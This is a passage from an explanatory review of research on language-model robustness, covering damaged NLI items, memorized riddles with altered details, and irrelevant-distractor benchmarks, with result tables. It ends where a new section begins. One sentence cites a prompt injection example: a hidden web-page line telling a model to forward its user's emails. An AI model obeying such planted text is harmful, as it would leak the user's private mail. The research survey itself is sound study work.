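Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the accuracy on damaged ones, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If $R$ is 100, the model is as accurate on damaged items as on intact ones, and if it is 0, its accuracy on damaged items is the same as random guessing.

GPT-4o, for example, scored 81.5% on intact MNLI items, where chance is 33.3%. Deleting the nouns cost it 20.9 points, after a correction explained below, which leaves 60.6%:

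$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{60.6 - 33.3}{81.5 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{27.3}{48.2} \approx 57$$

The published figure is 56, presumably because the researchers corrected the intact score as well.

The correction is needed because damaged text pushes models towards one label. GPT-4o's most common answer covered 38% of the intact items and 65% of those without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the score that the model gave each label, subtracted that label's average over all items, and picked the label with the highest result. This removes any increase that a label gets equally on every item. Without this step, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28.2 points, and $R$ would have been about 41. They could not apply the correction to Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which do not return these scores.

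Here are the results without nouns, in percent, with the three ANLI rounds averaged:

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, $R$ | ANLI, intact | ANLI, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
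| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model that had learned MNLI's cues. Model size had little effect on the share kept. The two OLMo models kept 68% and 70% on MNLI, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI items. Grok 4.7 was the exception, with nearly equal values of $R$ on the two benchmarks, but this is one model tested on 400 items per task.

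### Memory or cues?

If models stay accurate on damaged MNLI text because they memorized the items, their accuracy should fall least on items from the training data. If they rely on cues, it should fall least on items that can be solved from the hypothesis alone, until the damage removes the cue words.

The first prediction failed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public OLMo training data for 13-grams and found the premises of 21% of MNLI items, compared with about 72% in the first two rounds of ANLI. Exposure was therefore greater on ANLI, where the models kept less of their performance. Within each benchmark, they also compared the items whose premises they had found with the rest, using four models and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, where about 4 would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

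RoBERTa is also evidence that a model can have a high $R$ without having seen the test items. It had the highest $R$ on MNLI because it learned patterns from MNLI's training pairs. But the search found too few complete hypotheses to check whether having seen them helped, and it covered the data used to train OLMo 2, not OLMo 3. Closed models such as GPT-4o could still have memorized MNLI.

The second prediction held for only some models on MNLI itself. Like Gururangan and colleagues, the researchers called an item easy if a classifier could label it from the hypothesis alone. When they deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the model lost more on the easy items. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern. The cloud models did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2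 points more on the easy items when the nouns were deleted.

### Items that no model had seen

The 368 fresh pairs gave a clearer answer. They include 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues. The other 52 pair two versions of a sentence from a new Wikipedia article. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly without the premise, and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the cue-free items are not perfectly clean. These are the models' results, in percent:

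| Model | Intact: MNLI style / cue-free | $R$ without nouns: MNLI style / cue-free | $R$ with only nouns and verbs: MNLI style / cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
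| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. The items were new, so memorization cannot explain this. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. This second test removed the words that had helped the models on the MNLI-style items.

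When the cue-free items were intact, the models labelled between 93% and 98% of them correctly. They had not seen these items and had few of the familiar cues to go on, so they must have worked out most of the answers from the two sentences together. A model that knew only the published test, or only MNLI's cues, would have done far worse.

A model can use a cue without needing it, because it can draw on several kinds of evidence at once. As an invented example, suppose a model adds up points for "contradiction", with six coming from the meaning of the two sentences and one from the word "not". Removing "not" lowers the total from seven to six, which doesn't change the answer. But if someone deletes the nouns, the meaning may contribute almost nothing, and the one point from "not" decides the answer. The same model can therefore look like a careful reader on intact items and like a cue-follower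 on damaged ones.

On this account, a cue that pointed strongly enough to the wrong answer could still mislead a model on an intact item. The cue-free items do not test this, because they mostly lack cues rather than contain misleading ones. HANS does test it, and so did adding filler phrases that contain a negation, which lowered GPT-4's score on MNLI.

There are other reasons for caution about the 93% to 98% figures. Most items had a single annotator, a volunteer who was not a native English speaker, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only items on which every label matched the intended one. This filter removes subtle items as well as bad ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 74.2% on MNLI and 99.4% on the fresh MNLI-style items, so the new set is clearly easier, and comparing the two cannot show whether memory adds a few points to the MNLI score. Language models also wrote most of the hypotheses.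 The cue-free hypotheses are longer, which could explain part of the difference between the two styles.

Models can also answer damaged items correctly because they already know the answer. BioASQ contains yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. With the passages removed, five of the models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier found no useful cues in the wording of the questions. Someone who knows medicine could do this too. BioASQ is therefore a poor test of whether a model has read the evidence, even though answering from prior knowledge is neither a memory of the test nor a shortcut in the usual sense.

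### When the remembered answer is the trap

When a familiar puzzle is changed in one detail that makes its well-known answer wrong, the strongest cue, the familiar wording, still points to that answer. In one classic puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

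Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the colour counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must reach zero, so they must start with a difference that is a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so no colour can take over.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 in the puzzle to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all 47 turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it worked through the original puzzle's argument about remainders and never mentioned the pairing.

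They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial in this way. For 64 of them, they also moved the trivial version to a new setting with the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. This tests whether a model fails because it cannot solve the easy problem or because the wording reminds it of the hard one. The first three models below reason at length before answering, and the scores are in percent:

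| Model | All 97: original / trivial | Subset of 64: original / trivial / trivial in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 / 74.2 | 73 / 75 / 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 / 62.9 | 72 / 55 / 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 / 59.8 | 77 / 50 / 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 / 48.5 | 67 / 55 / 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 / 19.6 | 58 / 33 / 52 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy version than on the hard one. Each also did better when the easy version was in an unfamiliar setting, which is good evidence that memory of the original puzzle caused some of the errors. Memory doesn't explain all of them, since GPT-4o still got nearly half of the problems in new settings wrong. About a fifth of the answers from o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

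Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues call this kind of error phantom recall. In their 2025 paper, *PHANTOM RECALL*, leading models were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 altered versions.

*ReverseMath* (2026) found a similar error in mathematics. It reversed problems so that the original answer became part of the question and the model had to find something else. In one case, a model correctly worked out that the new answer was −1, then decided that a number of feet could not be negative and changed its answer to 20, the original answer. Models returned to the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, as one would expect if they had seen the older ones more in training.

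Memory also helps when a problem is in its usual form. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on famous probability paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same structure. The models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, but accuracy fell by over 20% on average on the disguised ones. On another altered problem, several models still gave the classic answer, "switch".

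### The newest scores on altered riddles

Fascendini and colleagues wrote altered riddles for models from 2026. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) has 30 such pairs, which nine models answered ten times each. To measure memory, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The results are in percent, and the two accuracy columns for the models are statistical estimates that allow for differences between riddles:

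| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 51.5 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 53.4 | 3 |
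| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for originals and by 0.76 for altered riddles. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering as if the removed trick were still there.

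But a model can remember a riddle and still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it got 91% of the altered ones right. It must have detected the changes and answered accordingly, as a careful reader would.

Some of the altered riddles are odd questions. Few people would ask how it is possible to arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, so a model might reasonably treat the question as a trick or a typing error. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting any answer that made logical sense, and people who read the same questions got 80.5% of them right. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested the typing-error explanation on 158 elementary problems with subtly changed conditions. Many models lost more than half of their score on the changed versions. Telling the models that the problem was correct as written helped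 somewhat but also tended to lower scores on the originals.

All nine models answered the riddles with extended reasoning switched off, and they might have scored higher with it on. Earlier evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Of the models Malek and colleagues tested, o3 dropped the least, by 13 points, but o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped about as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without extended reasoning. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high were among the best models on the original problems but often lost over 60% on the altered ones.

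Reasoning can even lead a model to reject the right answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which rabbits multiply every month, by stating that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning answered that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily", and gave the Fibonacci answer.

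By December 2026, newer models have replaced all of these. The closest recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses new questions instead of altered classics. It has 136 easy questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, each with three close variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, and sometimes the answer changes too. At least three of four people had solved each original question, and individual people got 90.8% of them right.

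The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted a group of four questions as solved only if the model got each of them right four times in a row. The top five solved 85.8% of the groups on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A single wrong answer among the sixteen fails the whole group. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its mistakes were random, it would pass only $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of the groups. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions that the models repeatedly get wrong. Many of these are probably picture questions, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models.

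## Do new distractors still mislead current models?

AddSent put one irrelevant sentence into a Wikipedia paragraph. Since 2023, researchers have added irrelevant facts to arithmetic problems, thousands of words of unrelated text before questions, and unused rules to logic puzzles. The results vary widely. One leading model of 2025 lost more than half its score on a task with several documents, while a leading model of 2026 ignored twenty irrelevant rules almost perfectly. The difference comes partly from how closely the added text resembles the evidence a model needs, and partly from how carefully the researchers checked that the right answer stayed the same.

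All of these tests use misleading facts, which a model could mistake for evidence for an answer. They don't cover planted instructions, which are meant to give the model a different task, such as a hidden line in a web page telling it to forward its user's emails.

### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant context to grade-school arithmetic problems, which substantially reduced accuracy, according to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026). Gema and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, which begins "You have a cat and a dog" and then states a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. If the question is how many animals you have, the answer is two whatever they weigh, but a model might try to use the numbers in a calculation.

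Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave problems of this kind to a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. The model put far more attention on the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Attention is only a rough guide to what caused an answer, but one would expect this pattern if the model was trying to use the extra numbers.

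The best-known study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. For a separate set called NoOp, they added clauses that sound relevant but require no operation. In an invented example, someone picks 20 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and six of Tuesday's apples are bruised. The total is still 50, but a model that uses every number it is given might subtract six.

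Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the first experiment, the one with new names and numbers, on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests, because a model that struggles with the original will probably struggle with its versions too. They therefore gave each problem its own baseline difficulty. If $p$ is the chance that a model answers correctly, their fuller analysis estimates

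$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_t + b\,v + c\,\gamma$$

Here $a_t$ is the baseline for problem $t$, and $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The last term adjusts for the size of the numbers. To get $\gamma$, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, then centred the sums on zero. For example, a problem containing 12 and 300 gets 1.08 + 2.48, or 3.56, before centring. If $b$ is below zero, the new versions are harder for that model even after adjusting for the problem's baseline and the size of its numbers.

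In the simpler analysis without $\gamma$, the new versions made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 20 models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of those eight models. The researchers also tried four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, such as giving the solutions as short Python programs. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect in any of these formats.

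This is a good reason to distrust the general claim about reasoning, but a non-significant result does not show that a model is unaffected. A model that gets 80 of the 100 original problems right has a standard error of about 4 points, so the analysis could miss a real drop of a few points. Many of the 20 models are also small and old, such as Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The criticism does not extend to NoOp, because Długosz and colleagues left the problems with irrelevant clauses out of their study. Those problems are more like AddSent, since they add something misleading instead of changing the numbers.

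### Noise in front of the question

Lee and colleagues built a much broader test in January 2026. NoisyBench has 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets and presents each in four settings. The model sees the question alone, after random documents, after random conversations from a chatbot's logs, or after a "hard negative", which is text that looks relevant but should not help. Most of the additions are longer than 12,000 tokens. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of 2025:

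| Dataset | Task | Alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Answering from search results | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Combining several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Musique | Combining several documents | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | Logical reasoning | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
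| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-Awareness | Signs of unwanted behaviour | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival-Instinct | Signs of unwanted behaviour | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench, retail | Customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench, airline | Customer service with tools | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

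Random documents lowered Gemini's score by at most 12.5 points on any dataset. Random chats lowered scores more, especially in the retail task, perhaps because an earlier conversation can look like part of the task. Hard negatives cut five of the eleven scores by more than 30 points and five others by 8 points or less.

Most of these scores are lenient. Outside the customer-service tasks, Lee and colleagues generally count a question as solved if at least one of several tries, usually eight, is right. A model loses the point only if every try is wrong, so the large drops are more serious than the same drops in ordinary accuracy.

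The headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is less informative. It belongs to the weakest of the seven models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, and it depends on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues combine the eleven scores $s_i$ with the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/s_i}$$

One very low score can sharply lower the harmonic mean. The small model's harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, mostly because it scored 0.8 on the retail task. An ordinary average of the same scores fell about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell 38% and the ordinary average 29%.

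How much each model lost depended on the benchmark. On MultihopRAG, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-R1 from 70.0 to 63.3. On SealQA, Gemini lost less than 2 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost almost 23. Gemini's loss on AIME was also small, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4.

On MultihopRAG with hard negatives, Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 in the main results but 61.0 as the untrained baseline in a later experiment of the same study. These scores should be close, so the unexplained gap is a reason for some caution about the other scores of around 30 on this dataset, including Gemini's.

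### Was the right answer still right?

Jia and Liang showed that their altered questions remained fair by having people answer them, whereas Lee and colleagues relied mainly on models. The hard negatives for the three document datasets came with the original benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others. They instructed it to make each problem harder without changing the answer. The model then checked whether each distractor fitted the question and whether it gave away the answer, and these checks removed 2.7% of the items.

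The checks do not fit the material very well. The prompts describe a distractor as an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice test, and one requires the distractor to be a date if the right answer is a date. That makes sense for a list of possible answers but not for a document thousands of words long.

The problem is most obvious in BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Many of its questions deliberately give too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In one, two parents named Noor and Miguel refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the model has to say which of them strictly obeys their husband. With a hard negative in front of the question, a model chose Noor. In its reasoning, it cited a story from the added text in which Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view, while Miguel makes decisions jointly with his wife. Although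 the story does not quite prove that Noor "strictly" obeys anyone, it is evidence on the exact point in question, so a careful person might choose her too.

The same items may have a second fault. In a run without distractors, the model's reasoning refers to an instruction that each document argues for one of the options. If the model received that instruction, the prompt itself encouraged it to pick a name.

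Lee and colleagues interpret the drops on BBQ as proof that even random text can cause misaligned behaviour, citing Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. But both of the lower scores come from the hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Guessing would not explain DeepSeek-R1's 33.7 either. If the study gave each BBQ question eight tries, as its general rule implies, a model choosing at random among three options would get at least one right about 96% of the time:

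$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^8 \approx 0.96$$

DeepSeek-R1 must have returned to the same wrong answers again and again, as it would if the added stories supported them.

The customer-service items have a similar weakness. In one, a customer with three bags prefers the cheapest suitable flight, and the distractor mentions a possible offer of a free checked bag, which could well matter to the customer.

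A document about related concepts cannot change the answer to a self-contained math problem, so DeepSeek-R1's loss of almost 35 points on AIME is better evidence of distraction than its larger loss on BBQ. Gemini lost only 4.5 points on AIME, which is little more than one problem in a set of about thirty.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) checked their items more thoroughly in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They added true but irrelevant information to charts, diagrams and photographs, and experts examined every altered picture to make sure the answer was unchanged. Of 800 pictures, 506 ended up in the test. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. Pictures and documents are too different for a direct comparison, but the test confirms that distractors can lower accuracy when the right answer is beyond dispute.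 The test also gives some reason to think human reviewers would have removed far more than 2.7% of NoisyBench.

### Unused rules in logic puzzles

A computer can prove that a distractor leaves a logic puzzle's answer unchanged. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 puzzles from rules such as "if a student has passed the exam and is enrolled in the final course, the student is eligible to graduate". The model must use the rules and some facts to label a conclusion true, false or unknown. A solution can take up to twenty steps.

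The distractors are rules that share a property with the real ones but never affect any conclusion. A program makes some of them by copying a real rule and replacing one property with a new one. The copy might say that a student who has passed the exam and is enrolled in the final course has a library card. Others link one to four new properties to a property from the puzzle. A language model translates the formal rules into English, then translates the English back into logic so that a theorem-proving program can confirm the answer.

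Zheng and colleagues tested each model on 576 puzzles at each number of distractors, and got these accuracies in percent:

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
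| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 |

Twenty distractors raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors from two puzzles to seven. Its answers still matched 99% of the labels across the whole set, which suggests that the answer key is sound. Other models' scores fell much more. Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly the same as GPT-5.4 on the plain puzzles but more than 8 points lower with distractors, so a good score on the plain puzzles did not guarantee resistance to distractors.

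Distractors occasionally helped. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, for example, missed a contradiction in one puzzle but found it when the puzzle included five extra rules. With distractors added, though, most models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse.

Islam and colleagues added up to 128 irrelevant rules to puzzles built on a four-step chain of the form "if A then B, if B then C". The extra rules use names that appear nowhere in the chain. Most of the sixteen open-weight models coped well, though the drop in performance with many distractors varied from model to model.

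This result is weaker than it looks because the right answer to every puzzle with only irrelevant rules was "True". A model that always answered "True" would have scored 100% with any number of distractors, just as models that relied on word overlap scored nearly 100% on the entailment half of HANS.

A third part of the study adds a premise that contradicts the chain, so the correct answer is "Indeterminate" instead. Models tuned to follow instructions, but without special training in reasoning, scored close to zero. Islam and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect contradictions, and it may be one, but a model that always answered "True" would produce the same pattern of scores. The prompt also didn't specify how to answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion, including the one in the question. Zheng and colleagues' puzzles are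 better evidence that a model can ignore irrelevant rules, because their three possible answers are equally common.

### What makes a distractor harmful?

Models generally do worse on long inputs, so a distractor might do harm simply by adding length. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, the model whose score fell the most with distractors. With twenty distractor rules, which add about 600 tokens to a puzzle, it scored 50.4%. With 600 tokens of the words "Unimportant Content" instead, it scored 75.7%, almost the same as with nothing added. Length alone therefore did not cause the drop, although the filler was very easy to recognise and this test covered only one model.

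Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with longer texts. They sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by similarity, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not make the output longer. When they mixed different kinds of distractor but kept the total length constant, the mixtures did more harm than any single kind.

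Their similarity result probably overstates the effect of resemblance, because the most similar distractors are mostly hard negatives, and some of those seem to contain real evidence for another answer. Zheng and colleagues' distractor rules avoid this problem, since they share properties with the real rules but prove nothing about the conclusion. A model that chooses rules by familiar words will follow these distractors and get no closer to the conclusion. In Islam and colleagues' puzzles, the same habit leads the model to the right chain, because no irrelevant rule mentions any of the names in that chain.

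The most misleading distractors therefore seem to be those that a reader could mistake for evidence. AddSent's sentences fit this description because they put an answer of the right type beside words from the question. When models answered wrongly in the picture test, they often mentioned the added information and treated it as evidence.

Distractor text can also mislead a model without offering any answer. In one NoisyBench item, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they got their jobs, and the question is which of them did very well in high school. Without distractors, a model correctly said that this could not be determined from the text. With random documents on other subjects added, it chose the lawyer, reasoning that stories usually portray bartenders as weaker students. Its published reasoning does not mention the documents. The longer text may have made the model read the question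 less carefully. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on MultihopRAG with random documents (41.0) than with hard negatives (63.3), so a distractor's resemblance to the question does not explain every failure.

The position of the added text also matters. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues put all of it before the question. When they instead put a random chat after the question, models tended to answer the last message in the chat, and performance dropped more than in any other arrangement. The models were mistaking which question to answer, and placing the question last would easily avoid this.

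### Does longer reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on HANS, and the evidence on whether it helps models handle distractors is also mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' puzzles, it helped a lot. Adding twenty distractors lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 21.5 points without reasoning and 2.6 points with it. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 points with it.

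Lee and colleagues compared reasoning length with accuracy by having models answer each question five times and sorting the answers by length. Without distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on some datasets and more accurate on others, such as Musique. With hard negatives as distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset tested.

Zheng and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, whereas Lee and colleagues compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones, so the two results answer different questions. Because Lee and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain why the longer attempts did worse. But the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused by a false lead.

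Sun and colleagues' picture test also compares ordinary models with versions given further training in reasoning. Distractors lowered the score of the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL by 6.3 points and the scores of its five reasoning versions by 8.1 to 12.8. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the ordinary version lost 1.2 points and the reasoning version 4.0. When the pictures were blurred or noisy instead, each reasoning version performed much like the model it came from. Training in reasoning apparently made these small models somewhat more likely to reason from an irrelevant detail, even though they could perceive the pictures about as well as before.

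Lee and colleagues also tried to train models to ignore distractors. Prompting helped little, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered most scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, worked better, especially when the model also earned a reward for identifying the useful information in the text. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer reward alone and to 33.4 with both rewards. Qwen3-30B's average rose from 41.6 to 42.3 and 44.4, respectively. The training and test distractors came from different questions but were made by the same kind of procedure, so, as in Wang and Bansal's experiments with AddSent, the gain might not extend to distractors of another design.

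Agents, which are models that can call a search tool or a calculator and plan several steps, did better than plain models on clean questions but worse on noisy ones. One likely reason is that an agent can carry an early mistake into its later searches.

### Edited passages and easy questions

The distractors so far come from researchers who wanted to make a task harder, but texts also change for ordinary reasons. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) replaced SQuAD's paragraphs with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history, keeping only the questions whose listed answers still appeared in the new text. Sixteen BERT-family models lost at most about 1.5% of their overall F1 score.

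To find harder cases, Wu and colleagues collected questions on which the edits had misled these models and gave them to larger ones. They counted a reply as correct if it contained a listed answer, so models were not penalized for answering in full sentences. On one set of 234 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, or 17 more wrong answers. Falcon-7B had the largest relative drop, 28%, on a second set, where its already low score fell from 32.8% to 23.5%. Because the questions were chosen for having misled other models, these results are little guide to how often an ordinary edit causes a wrong answer.

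People could still answer 86% of the 210 problem cases that the researchers checked. Most of the rest were questions with no answer in the paragraph, which people might also have got wrong with the original text.

Errors depended on where the passage was edited, while the kind of edit made little difference. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the passages that caused no errors and in 34.5% of those that did. Most failures therefore seem to involve rewording of the relevant sentence, which is a different weakness from following an irrelevant one. On HotpotQA, where the researchers edited the relevant documents and left the distracting ones alone, none of the reported scores fell by more than 2.4%. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier.

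*Humanity's First Exam* tests the newest models on a related skill, answering close variants of an easy question correctly every time. The five best models were nearly always right on a single try but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers to a group of questions had to be right.

Kelly and colleagues calculated the stricter score from six answers to each question. If $c$ of them are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

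$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer among the group's 24 lowers the score from 100% to 33%. The 86% is a useful warning for anyone who needs the same task done correctly thousands of times, but it does not mean the models get 14% of easy questions wrong.

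People took the test under a different rule. Four people each answered the original question in every group once, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. This score is not comparable to the 86%, because four people being right once is different from one person being right repeatedly. It does show that people sometimes get these questions wrong.

Choosing questions that earlier models had failed could make the test unfair to similar models, as with ANLI, but 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions. They also discarded 115 of the 251 groups whose original question people had found easy enough, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer in the key or a variant that had changed the task. Questions chosen because models fail them can evidently contain many faults until people check them closely.

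Visual perception caused 73% of the errors, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. The weaker models have a broader problem with consistency. The share of groups that the worst of the 18 models solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved reliably. For the most reliable model, the gap was 7.6 points.

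## What do these failures prove about understanding and about danger?

Outside research papers, some writers soon used the results on distractors and word overlap to argue that machines do not understand language, and others to argue that relying on machines is dangerous. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

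### The argument about understanding

Written out in steps, the argument about understanding goes like this:

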